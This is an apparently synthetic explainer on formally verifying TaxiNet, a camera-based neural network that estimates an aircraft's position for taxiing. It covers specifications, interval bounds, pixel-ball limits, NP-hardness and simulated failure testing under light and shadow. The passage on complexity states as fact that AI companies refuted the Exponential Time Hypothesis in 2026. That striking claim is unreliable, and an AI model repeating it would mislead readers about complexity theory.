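# Verifying neural network perception for runways under changing light, layout and markings

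## The taxiing task and the basic ideas of verification

Some experimental aircraft use a camera and a neural network to locate themselves on a runway. The network estimates the aircraft's position from each image, and a controller uses the estimate to steer or land the aircraft. Verifying such a system means showing that it meets its safety requirement in all the conditions where it has to work. This is difficult because the same spot on a runway looks different at dawn, under cloud or with fresh rubber on the paint, and no formula describes all the images the camera could take. Researchers have tried simulated runs, several kinds of mathematical proof, measured limits on the network's error, and real images with monitoring in flight. Much of this work uses the same example, a taxiing system from Boeing.

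### TaxiNet and its requirement

Boeing developed the system, TaxiNet, for the Assured Autonomy project of DARPA, the US defence research agency. It is a simple prototype, not intended for deployment. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates two quantities: the crosstrack error, the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the runway centreline, and the heading error, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the direction of the runway. A network that does this is called a perception network. A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. This repeating cycle is called the closed loop.

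The perception network has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*). Most proofs use a much smaller related network, TinyTaxiNet, which takes greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels.

Boeing's requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Fremont and colleagues wrote this in Metric Temporal Logic, a notation for statements about how quantities behave over time:

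□ (CTE ≤ 1.5)

CTE is the crosstrack error, here a plain distance in metres, and the box means "at every moment". Many of their simulated runs began up to 8 m from the centreline, where this formula can be false from the outset, so for those runs they used a weaker one:

◇[0,10] □ (CTE ≤ 1.5)

The diamond with its interval means "at some moment in the first 10 seconds". The aircraft has to get within 1.5 m of the centreline by then and stay there until the run ends at 30 seconds. An aircraft that reaches the centreline at 6 seconds but is 2 m away from it at 20 seconds violates the formula.

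Other groups use looser limits for the same task. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used limits from their industry partner, 8 m of crosstrack error and 35° of heading error, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses the same limits. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) set the limit at 10 m from the centreline, which is the edge of the runway. An aircraft could taxi 7 m off the centreline the whole way and satisfy all of these limits. A claim that the taxiing system has been proved safe therefore means little unless the reader knows which limit was used.

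The network has to cope with a wide range of images. Fremont and colleagues name three sources of variation: lighting, changes in runway geometry, and disturbances such as tyre marks. In their simulations, afternoon shadows and a crossing runway were each enough to cause errors in the original TaxiNet. All three sources can change the image while the aircraft's position relative to the centreline stays the same. The state consists of the physical quantities that matter for control, which here are only the crosstrack error and the heading error. It does not determine the image. Anything else that changes the image is an environment condition.

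### For every state and every environment condition

A specification states precisely what the system must do and under which states and environment conditions. Setting out one cycle of the closed loop helps in writing a specification for the taxiing task. The last two rows below come from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), which studied a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 metres per second.

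| Part of the loop | Formula |
|---|---|
| Camera | image = h(p, θ, e) |
| Perception network | (p̂, θ̂) = N(image) |
| Controller | φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂ |
| Aircraft | p ← p + v Δt sin θ, and θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ |

Here p is the signed crosstrack error (the sign gives the side), θ is the heading error, e is the environment condition, and hats mark estimates. The steering angle is φ, the speed is v, the distance between the front and back wheels is L (5 m), and the time step is Δt. The specification requires that |p| ≤ 1.5 at every step until the end, for every starting state in a stated set and whichever environment conditions from a stated set occur at each step.

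Akinwande and colleagues use this form and let e change freely from one step to the next. This allows runs in which noon turns to dusk and back within a second. A proof under this assumption also covers steady light, but an attempted proof may fail because of flicker that would not occur on a real runway.

A computer can calculate with every row of the table except the first. The network is a very long formula, but the letter h is only a name for whatever the camera and the world do together.

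An open-loop property concerns only the second row. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives the general form: if the input x lies in a set X, then the output N(x) lies in a set Y. In local robustness, the most familiar case, X contains a given image and all specified small changes to it, such as every image in which no pixel differs from it by more than ε, and Y contains the outputs that count as correct. A closed-loop property concerns where the aircraft goes over time, so it involves all four rows repeatedly.

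Whether the network's estimates are accurate and whether the aircraft meets Boeing's requirement are separate questions. Suppose the perception network always reports a crosstrack error 1 m too high and gets the heading right. The controller stops steering when −0.74(p + 1) = 0, so the aircraft settles at p = −1, which is 1 m from the centreline. Every crosstrack estimate is wrong, but the requirement still holds. With a constant error of 2 m it fails. A low average error does not guarantee that the requirement holds either. On 11,108 images from their industry partner, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured a mean absolute error of 1.185 m for TaxiNet's crosstrack estimate and 7.86° for its heading estimate. The crosstrack figure is below 1.5 m, but if the large errors are concentrated on one stretch of runway, the aircraft can leave the permitted band there even if the estimates are good elsewhere.

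### Looking for failures and proving there are none

Falsification is a search for a case that violates the specification. Each trial runs the closed loop in a simulator from a chosen starting state and environment condition, then checks whether the run satisfies the formula. A single violation shows that the specification is false. No number of successful runs can prove it true, because time of day and position vary continuously and the search can test only some of their values. Păsăreanu and colleagues likewise state that falsification can find counterexamples but cannot guarantee that a property holds.

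Formal verification is a proof that the specification holds for every case in a stated set. A verifier, a tool that attempts such proofs, can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Liu and colleagues classify methods by how reliable these results are. A method is sound if it never reports that a false specification holds. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete because they replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to compute. The larger set can include outputs that violate the specification even when the exact set does not.

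Of the two, soundness matters more for an aircraft and is harder for an outsider to check. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no comparable test for an answer of "holds". The rules of the annual competition for verifiers, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), reflect this. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. When tools disagreed, the organisers asked for a valid counterexample from the tool that reported a violation. One entrant, SobolBox, searches a cleverly chosen sample of inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes that answer as "high-confidence but unsound".

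When a sound method proves a property, that property holds for every input in the stated set. The proof can still give false comfort about a runway, because somebody has to choose the set and may leave out conditions that matter. If the set contains no images with shadows, the proof doesn't establish whether the property holds for images that have them.

The natural standard for that choice is the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which a system has to work. Fremont and colleagues defined something close to one for TaxiNet, which they call its nominal operating regime. It covers 6 am to 6 pm, six types of cloud, rain or no rain, starting points up to 8 m to either side of the centreline and up to 2,000 m down the runway, and headings up to 30° off the runway's direction. European aviation guidance includes a similar objective, which He and Schumann list in *Statistical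 Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*. It requires developers to identify and record the operating parameters that drive their choice of training, validation and test data. If a proof covers only part of the operational design domain, other evidence has to cover the rest.

### How a verifier bounds a network's output

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the multipliers and constants, which stay the same afterward. The trained network is therefore an ordinary function, and one can ask how large its output gets over a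 range of inputs.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the method on a network small enough to follow by hand. Its inputs are x, between 4 and 6, and y, between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 20.

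Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If x lies between 4 and 6 and y lies between 1 and 5, then 2x + 3y lies between 8 + 3 = 11 and 12 + 15 = 27, and x + y lies between 5 and 11. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The output is the first value minus the second. The verifier computes its lower bound as the lowest first value minus the highest second value, 11 − 11 = 0, and its upper bound as the highest first value minus the lowest second value, 27 − 5 = 22.

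This range is sound, since no input in the box gives an output outside it, but it is too wide to be useful, because 22 exceeds 20. The output can never be 22, because the first neuron reaches 27 only when x = 6 and y = 5, while the second drops to 5 only when x = 4 and y = 1. The arithmetic reduces each neuron to a range, which leaves out the fact that both neurons share the same x and y. The output is x + 2y, which runs from 6 to 16, so the property is true, but the verifier has to answer "unknown".

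The remedy is to cut the input set into pieces and bound each piece separately. Cutting the range of y in half is enough here:

| Range of y | 2x + 3y | x + y | Bound on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (whole) | 11 to 27 | 5 to 11 | 0 to 22 |
| 1 to 3 | 11 to 21 | 5 to 9 | 2 to 16 |
| 3 to 5 | 17 to 27 | 7 to 11 | 6 to 20 |

Neither half exceeds 20, and together the halves make up the whole set, so the property holds. Narrower ranges reduce the error from the contradictory pairings that produced the 22. The choice of input to split matters, because halving x instead gives an upper bound of 21, which is too high to prove the property. ReluVal, the tool that Wang and colleagues built, splits the input with the most influence on the output, which here is y. Quartering y lowers the bound to 19, but splitting y alone, however finely, never gets it below 18. Getting close to the true maximum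 of 16 requires splitting x too.

Carrying formulas forward instead of ranges also helps. If the verifier keeps the formulas 2x + 3y and x + y for the two neurons, it can subtract them to get x + 2y and arrive at 6 to 16 without any cutting. This gives the exact range only because both neurons stay positive. A neuron that computed x − y on the same inputs would range from −1 to 5 before its ReLU. The ReLU would change negative values to 0 and leave positive ones unchanged, which no single linear formula can describe. The verifier can instead bound the ReLU between straight lines, for instance with 5(z + 1)/6 as the upper line, where z = x − y. At z = 0 that line gives 0.83 while the true value is 0, and such gaps add up in a deep network.

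*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes another way to split the problem for these neurons. The verifier treats z < 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate subproblems, and the ReLU is exactly linear in each. If carried to the end, this method is complete for ReLU networks, but n undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ subproblems. For curved activation functions such as the sigmoid, splitting tightens the bounds but does not make the method complete. This limit applies to TaxiNet, because its final layers before the output use exponential linear units, which curve below zero.

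Current tools combine these ideas. The winner of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, pushes linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor and splits the problem into smaller cases where those bounds are too loose. One of that year's benchmarks comes from the taxiing task and tests whether a steering network's output stays within a margin of a simple linear formula. This benchmark is open-loop, with four inputs and about 203,000 parameters. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the 2026 round in Lisbon, which again compared tools for scalability and speed.

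To determine where the aircraft can go, the verifier has to carry such bounds through the controller and the equations of motion. Suppose it has shown that, for a small box of states, the crosstrack estimate lies between 0.5 and 2.5 m and the heading estimate between −1° and 1°. The controller's formula then gives a steering angle between −2.29° and 0.07°, and the equations of motion turn that range into a box of possible next states. Repeating the calculation yields the reachable set, which is every state the aircraft can reach, or a larger set that is sure to contain them. If that set never touches the forbidden region, the closed-loop property holds. But each step starts from the previous step's overestimate, so the excess can accumulate over many steps. Akinwande and colleagues divide their 16-second taxi run into 320 steps.

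Halving input ranges also becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows, as *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) notes. Halving both input ranges of the toy network gives four boxes, but doing the same for every pixel in an 8 × 16 image gives 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A colour image of the size TaxiNet takes contains 216,000 numbers.

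## Why the set of possible runway images is hard to specify and search

Verification is difficult both because the images are large and because nobody knows how to write down the set of runway images that a proof should cover.

### No formula for the camera

There are 256¹²⁸, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible 8 × 16 greyscale images with 256 brightness levels per pixel. Nearly all of them look like static. The specification should cover only the images the camera could take on this runway. Katz and colleagues point out that this would require defining every image in pixel space that looks like a runway.

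In the notation of the closed loop, the set looks easy to write:

{ h(p, θ, e) : |p| ≤ 8 m, |θ| ≤ 30°, e in E }

E is the set of environment conditions, and the hard part to specify is h, which produces the image. In X-Plane, the flight simulator that drew the images for much of the TaxiNet research, h is a large program that looks up surface textures, works out which objects hide others and adds up the light. In principle, someone could expand that program into one enormous formula, but it would describe only X-Plane's simulated runway, and no such program exists for a real camera on a real runway.

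Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020), in *CAMUS*, met the same problem with self-driving cars. They write the property to be proved with two blanks in it:

∀x ∈ ?, Φ?(f(x))

Verifying a network f requires specifying a set of images and a property that f(x) must satisfy for every image x in that set. The property is hard to specify because a verifier cannot check "the car avoids every pedestrian in the image" without the pedestrians' positions, which the pixels do not list. Software that could extract those positions without error would already have solved the perception problem. *CAMUS* proposes ranging over scene settings instead of images. If g is the simulator, s a full list of its settings, and Φ the property, the statement becomes "for every s, Φ(s, f(g(s)))". This specifies both the images and the property, because g generates each image from s, and s contains the pedestrians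 and their positions. However, the verifier needs at least part of g as a formula, and the paper demonstrated the method on a toy driving problem.

Taxiing is easier to specify than driving in one respect, because crosstrack error is a distance, whereas nobody has an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like. Once the aircraft's state is known, the property to verify is that the network's estimate lies within some tolerance of the true crosstrack error p. But there is still no definition of the set of runway images for which this property must hold.

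### Why a pixel ball is the wrong set

Local robustness avoids the need for a formula describing all possible runway images by starting from one recorded image and letting each pixel change by up to ε. The resulting set, called a pixel ball, is easy to specify, and verifiers handle it well. It describes sensor noise reasonably well, but it is a poor description of a runway under changing conditions because it omits some images those conditions can produce and includes others that could not occur.

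Let brightness run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and take a recorded image containing only a runway at 0.5 and a centreline at 0.8. The ball around this image contains every image whose pixels each differ from it by at most ε, here 0.15. Darkening the line and brightening the runway by 0.15 each brings both to 0.65, so the ball contains a uniformly grey image. The ball around a second recorded image, taken 3 m further to the side, contains the same grey image. If the specification requires estimates within 1 m of the truth, the network must output a number between −1 and 1 for the grey image and also a number between 2 and 4. No network can do both, so none can satisfy the specification. This happens whenever ε is at least half the contrast between line and runway. For worn paint with a contrast of 0.1, an ε of 0.05 is enough.

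If a cloud dims the whole scene by a fifth, the line's brightness drops from 0.80 to 0.64 and the runway's from 0.50 to 0.40. Anyone can still see the line, but its pixels have changed by 0.16, so this image lies outside the ball that contains the blank image.

A tyre mark changes a few pixels by a large amount. Suppose it darkens six of the 128 pixels by 0.7. A ball that includes it needs an ε of 0.7, but an ε of 0.3 is already enough to erase the line and redraw it somewhere else. Measuring the size of a change differently does not help much. By Euclidean distance, the tyre mark is √(6 × 0.7²) = 1.71 away from the original image. Changing all 128 pixels by 0.15 gives √(128 × 0.15²) = 1.70, so a Euclidean ball that just reaches the tyre mark also contains the blank image.

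Katz and colleagues point out that pixel noise leaves out variations such as lighting and skid marks. They also note that earlier work had found sequences of pixel noise that made a network steer the aircraft off the runway. Such a sequence violates a noise specification, but it is weak evidence about how the network would respond to clouds or skid marks. Durand, Gariel and colleagues, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, describe another problem in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026). A large enough ball of pixel noise around an image may contain the images that a moving camera produces, but it contains so many others that the resulting bounds are too loose to prove anything.

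Another simple shape would not fit exactly either, because standard verification tools take convex sets and the set of runway images is not convex. A convex set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Averaging an image with the centreline on the left and one with it on the right gives an image with two faint lines of brightness 0.65. No runway with a single centreline looks like that, but every convex set that contains both images also contains their average.

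Local robustness is also the wrong requirement, because it fixes the correct output at the recorded position even though the correct output changes when the aircraft moves. Girard-Satabin and colleagues define a global version, in which any two images within ε of each other must get the same output, and call it intractable to verify. A position estimator should not satisfy this property anyway. If an aircraft slid sideways from the centreline to 8 m away and took a picture every millimetre, each picture would differ from the one before by less than ε. All the pictures would then have to get the same output, so the network would report the same position at 8 m as on the centreline. A useful specification lets the estimate change with the aircraft's state and limits its error, which again requires knowing the state behind each image.

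### Counting simulated runs

A search over scene settings avoids the pixel problem, since the simulator turns each setting into an image. Fremont and colleagues varied six numbers in their 30-second runs: three for the aircraft's starting position and heading, and one each for cloud type, rain and time of day. Trying ten levels of every number in every combination takes 10⁶ runs, or about 347 days of simulated time. (There were only six cloud types, which brings it down to 208 days.)

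They originally included parameters for the position and appearance of a tyre mark, but removed them when experiments showed that the mark had a negligible effect. That was sensible for their purpose, but the finding covers only one network and one kind of mark, and a retrained network might react differently. If one mark needs four numbers (two for position, one for length and one for darkness), the grid grows to 10¹⁰ runs, which would take about 9,500 years. Ten thousand simulators working in parallel would finish in about a year, but adding a second tyre mark would bring the time back up to 9,500 years.

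Testing every point on a grid can still miss failures between the points. Ten evenly spaced starting points along 2,000 m of runway are 222 m apart, and two of them fall at 1,333 m and 1,556 m. The original TaxiNet veered off the runway when it started between roughly 1,350 and 1,500 m, because another runway crosses there, and none of the ten points falls in that range.

Testing a grid of points can also prove what happens between them if one knows how fast the outcome can change from one point to the next. Durand and colleagues use such a limit, called a Lipschitz constant. If a quantity changes by at most L per degree of camera rotation, its value at one angle bounds its value at all nearby angles. They can calculate L because they have a formula for how each pixel depends on the camera's angle. Nobody can calculate L for a renderer that can be run but whose formulas are unavailable, and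 an estimate from more runs could miss faster changes between the sampled angles.

Random sampling avoids the growth in runs as parameters are added, but it supports a weaker claim. With 4,000 random runs, the estimated share of successful runs is accurate to about 1.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, whether the scene has six parameters or sixty. If none of the 4,000 fails, the true failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,300. But that rate applies only to the mix of conditions the tester chose to sample, and a failure confined to one hour of winter mornings may hardly affect it.

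### What NP-completeness rules out

Even with a suitable set of inputs, checking a network over that set can still be hard. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on inputs and outputs is NP-complete. An example is deciding whether any input in a given box makes the output too large.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause of a formula true, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can compute a clause:

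y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

The value y is 0 if a, b and c are all 0, and 1 if any of them is 1. A negated variable enters as 1 − a. The network adds up the values for all n clauses, and the sum can reach n only if some assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies the whole formula. Further ReLUs force the inputs close to 0 or 1. A tool that quickly answered every question about every ReLU network would therefore also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, and every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

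Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the original argument. One flaw was that the argument had not shown that a violating input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. They also proved that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so making the network shallower does not remove the difficulty.

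The theorem rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network, unless P = NP. It does not show that any particular network is hard to verify. For example, the same 2017 paper reports verifying properties of 45 prototype networks for an airborne collision avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Splitting every ReLU into its two cases could have produced 2³⁰⁰ subproblems, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but the solver could ignore many of the ReLUs. The theorem also does not apply to a tool that sometimes answers "unknown".

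Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that when random noise of standard deviation 1/2048 is added to every weight, no exact verifier is fast on average for every starting network, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms. The difficulty therefore need not depend on weights chosen to line up exactly. Soltanalian adds that this does not show typical trained networks to be hard.

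A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear formula within each one, so a verifier can check the regions one by one. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d) for n neurons in each hidden layer, ℓ layers and d inputs. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons (ℓ = 2), this expression equals 10⁴ for two inputs and 10²⁵⁶ for 128 pixels.

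They also concluded that no method could do essentially better, but that conclusion assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so the claim of optimality has lost its support. The NP-completeness result still stands because it does not depend on the hypothesis. The refutation did not make verification faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

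The theorem is probably the smallest difficulty in verifying runway perception, because it concerns how long verification takes once the set of input images is fixed. Even if verification were instant, somebody would still have to specify which images to check.

### Conditions that combine, and conditions that hide the runway

Testing one condition at a time would take fewer tests but miss important failures. In simulations by Fremont and colleagues, TaxiNet did much worse at 8 am under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky. At 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky, when the aircraft's shadow fell across the image. A tester who varied the clouds only at 8 am would miss the problem with clear skies at 2 pm.

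Testing conditions in pairs takes fewer runs than testing the full grid. With six parameters at ten levels each, the 15 pairs take 1,500 runs, or 12.5 hours of simulated taxiing. Testing all groups of three takes 20,000 runs, or just under a week. These tests can catch failures that depend on only two or three conditions, provided the fixed values of the others do not mask them. The afternoon failure depends on two, cloud and time of day, but there is no guarantee that the next one will. Girard-Satabin and colleagues point to a fatal crash in which a partly automated car's camera did not distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, a combination that a test designer would have struggled to think of beforehand.

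An image can also lack information that the network needs. If the truck and the sky have the same brightness, the edge between them may not appear. Where two runways cross, the crossing hides both the centreline and the edge markings of the runway in use. If two positions 3 m apart give identical images there, the network has to return the same estimate for both, so it is wrong by at least 1.5 m in one of them. Retraining cannot fix this if the network processes only one image at a time. The designer has to exclude such places from the specification, let the system report that it has no estimate, or add memory or another sensor.

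### Errors that last

In a closed loop, the effect of perception errors depends on when they occur as well as how large they are. Suppose we simulate the taxiing task's controller and equations of motion with a time step of 0.05 s, starting the aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead. If the network reports a crosstrack error 5 m too high in one image, the controller steers 3.7° for one time step, which turns the aircraft by about 0.2°. The controller then uses later images to correct the turn, and the aircraft stays within 3 cm of the centreline. If the network makes the same error in every image, the aircraft crosses the 1.5 m limit after about 4 seconds.

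Eighty bad estimates scattered through a run, half too high and half too low, would largely cancel out, but eighty in a row that are all too high or all too low break the requirement. Consecutive similar errors are more realistic, because a shadow or low sun lasts for more than one frame. As the aircraft drifts, the camera's view also changes, and the network may be even less accurate on the new view.

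A constant heading error also pushes the aircraft sideways. With an error of 2.5°, the aircraft settles 1.49 m from the centreline, almost exactly Boeing's limit.

Searching over whole runs is harder than searching over single images because the environment condition can change at each step. If it can switch between just two values at each of 320 steps, there are 2³²⁰ possible sequences, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. Assuming that the condition stays constant during a run removes this growth. That assumption is reasonable for the sun, but less so for patches of shade or rubber that the aircraft rolls past.

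### How many numbers describe the scene

In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry make a general argument about formal verification that covers several of these difficulties. A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. They argue that for a perception network, the environment model and the property are hard even to write down.

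In their account of environment modelling, the traditional approach lets the environment do anything within broad limits. For a self-driving car, this allows other drivers to behave so badly that an accident is always possible, and the verifier then reports useless failures. Narrower limits or probabilities make the results more useful, but they require knowledge of the environment that the designer may not have, including which variables matter. They recommend using probabilities where data support them and letting the environment do anything within limits elsewhere. They also suggest working backwards from the system to find assumptions that are sufficient for safety and that sensors can check during operation. For taxiing, one such assumption might be that no other runway crosses the view.

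Nobody can define formally what a perception network should recognise. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents the toolkit that Fremont and colleagues later used on TaxiNet, calls such a specification "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write. Both *VERIFAI* and the TaxiNet study recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system first. Boeing's 1.5 m rule does this. It does not refer to pixels, but engineers can use it to derive how much error the network may make. This approach largely settles which property to prove, but leaves open which images the aircraft will encounter.

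The set of possible runway images may be easier to specify than the number of pixels suggests, and Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry give part of the reason. An image with many pixels may show a scene with few degrees of freedom. On a clean, dry runway under a clear sky, five numbers determine most of the image: the aircraft's crosstrack error, heading error and distance along the runway, and two angles for the sun. The possible images then form a thin, curved surface within the space of all pixel values. This surface is not convex, but a box of scene settings is, so a verifier can work with the box if it has a formula for computing the pixels from the settings.

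Two kinds of method try to provide that formula. Durand and colleagues derive it from geometry, which works when the scene is nearly flat, as a runway is. In their 2021 taxiing proof, Katz and colleagues used a surrogate, a learned image generator, in place of the camera. This replaced 128 pixel inputs with four, the two state variables and two more for all other variation in the images.

Physics limits the number of variables needed to describe the aircraft's position and sunlight, but does much less to limit those needed for the runway surface. Describing a hundred tyre marks with four numbers each takes 400 numbers, about three times the number of pixels in TinyTaxiNet's image. A proof about one runway can treat the existing marks as fixed rather than as variables, but it then covers that surface only until new landings leave more rubber on it.

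## Simulated taxi runs under varied light, weather and runway position

When Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet in X-Plane in 2020, the original network failed Boeing's requirement in almost half of the runs. Much of the study's value comes from how they diagnosed these failures.

Boeing gave a team at the University of California, Berkeley, a trained version of TaxiNet but did not say which images it had used for training, so the team started without knowing where the network was likely to be weak. After the team drew its first conclusions, Boeing disclosed the training settings, and the team trained its own copy and repeated the experiments. The results were qualitatively the same. The figures below come from the second round.

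### Drawing scenes and scoring runs

The team described its test conditions in Scenic, a programming language in which a variable can have a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. Each execution of the program produces one scene, with values for six parameters covering position, heading, weather and time. The VerifAI toolkit sends the scene to X-Plane, which simulates 30 seconds of taxiing.

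The program chose starting positions, headings and times of day uniformly from the nominal operating regime. Only some of X-Plane's six cloud types are compatible with rain, so it chose rain and clouds together. With probability 2/3 it chose no rain and any cloud type. Otherwise it chose a compatible cloud type and between 25% and 100% rain, because X-Plane seemed to show no rain below about 25%. These probabilities affect every success rate in the study. A third of the runs were rainy, and 6 am was as common as noon, regardless of a real airport's climate and timetable.

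A pass or a fail does not tell the tester how close a run came to the limit, so VerifAI also gives each run a robustness score, ρ. The score is positive if the run satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative if it clearly violates it. For the weaker formula, with its 10 seconds of grace, the usual definition of robustness reduces to

ρ = 1.5 − (largest crosstrack error between 10 s and 30 s)

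in metres. An aircraft that stays within 1.2 m after the tenth second scores 0.3, and one that strays to 2 m scores −0.5. A search method can use the score to move towards worse scenes even before it has found a violation.

Random simulations were enough to find failures in TaxiNet. In more than 4,000 runs, it met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs.

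### Isolating the causes

VerifAI stored the scene and score of every run in a table, and the team plotted the score against each parameter. Time of day strongly affected the score. Almost all late-morning runs passed, while early-morning runs consistently failed, which the team attributed to dim light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* later found a related pattern in a set of images from Boeing, where both the frequency and the kind of error differed markedly between bright and dark groups.

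Performance was similar along the runway except near the crossing with another runway, at about 1,450 m. There the score dropped to around −30, which means the aircraft ended up more than 30 m from the centreline. The team identified the crossing from the airport map.

The poor results between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky were harder to explain, because the runway was bright and easy to see. Brightness could not be the problem, since the network did very well at noon. The team compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. The shadow was much fainter under cloud.

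To test this explanation, they wrote a second Scenic program with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, so that only the time of day changed. They chose the times with a Halton sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling does. They ran the test twice, once normally and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane, which is possible only in a simulator. The score fluctuated strongly through the afternoon in the normal test, but the fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off. This is better evidence than the team had for the other two causes, which they inferred from plots and images without removing the suspected cause.

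The team also reran the failed runs it had found, this time giving the controller the true crosstrack and heading errors instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the network's inaccurate estimates had caused all of those failures.

The controller can also be worth changing, because one that is safe with perfect estimates can still work poorly with a network that makes mistakes. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) examined several steering controllers using errors measured on X-Plane images. One controller reacted so strongly to the crosstrack estimate that it over-corrected when the estimate was wrong and drove the aircraft off the runway.

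### Retraining the network

Fremont and colleagues next retrained the network on images from their own Scenic program. They sampled new scenes at random, took one image from each, and kept the training set size and training settings unchanged. A second version used scenes from a Halton sequence instead.

A third version used different starting positions for the aircraft. Half of the training scenes came from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 m, which contains the intersection, and 35% came from the first 400 m, where performance was also weak. Each stretch had previously supplied 20%.

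| Network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on Halton scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with emphasis on weak stretches | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from more varied training images. The new networks performed consistently through the day and under every cloud type. If each network was tested on about 4,000 runs, the difference between 82% and 83% could easily be chance, but the drop from 3.9% to 0.6% could not.

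At the intersection, the third network rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. It also did worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway, despite having the highest overall score. The team suggests that a larger training set might help, although training cannot restore markings that the crossing hides.

The team also checked whether VerifAI could find the weak stretches automatically. It used cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly shifts the probabilities towards scenes that have scored badly. After about 1,200 runs on the first retrained network, the sampler was choosing starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 m about 79% of the time and between 1,200 and 1,400 m about 16%. Most of the rest were in the first 200 m.

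Adding such scenes to an existing training set did not help. The team took the first retrained network, enlarged its training and validation sets by 20%, and trained it for another 20 epochs, or passes through the data. More images from the general program raised the success rate from 82% to 85%. Images from the failure scenes the sampler had found left it at 82%, and images of the intersection alone lowered it to 73%.

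With the extra images, the intersection made up about a quarter of the training set. The third network's training set had about the same share, and that network reached 86%, so the share alone does not explain the loss. A developer who retrains a network to fix one failure has to test all the other conditions again.

Even the best of these networks failed in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

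### Searching for rarer failures

Random runs exposed TaxiNet's failures because it failed so often. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) studied a controller that passed its random tests. The controller used a small network that takes an 8 × 16 greyscale image once a second. The software first adjusts each image's average brightness to a fixed value, partly to cope with changes in lighting.

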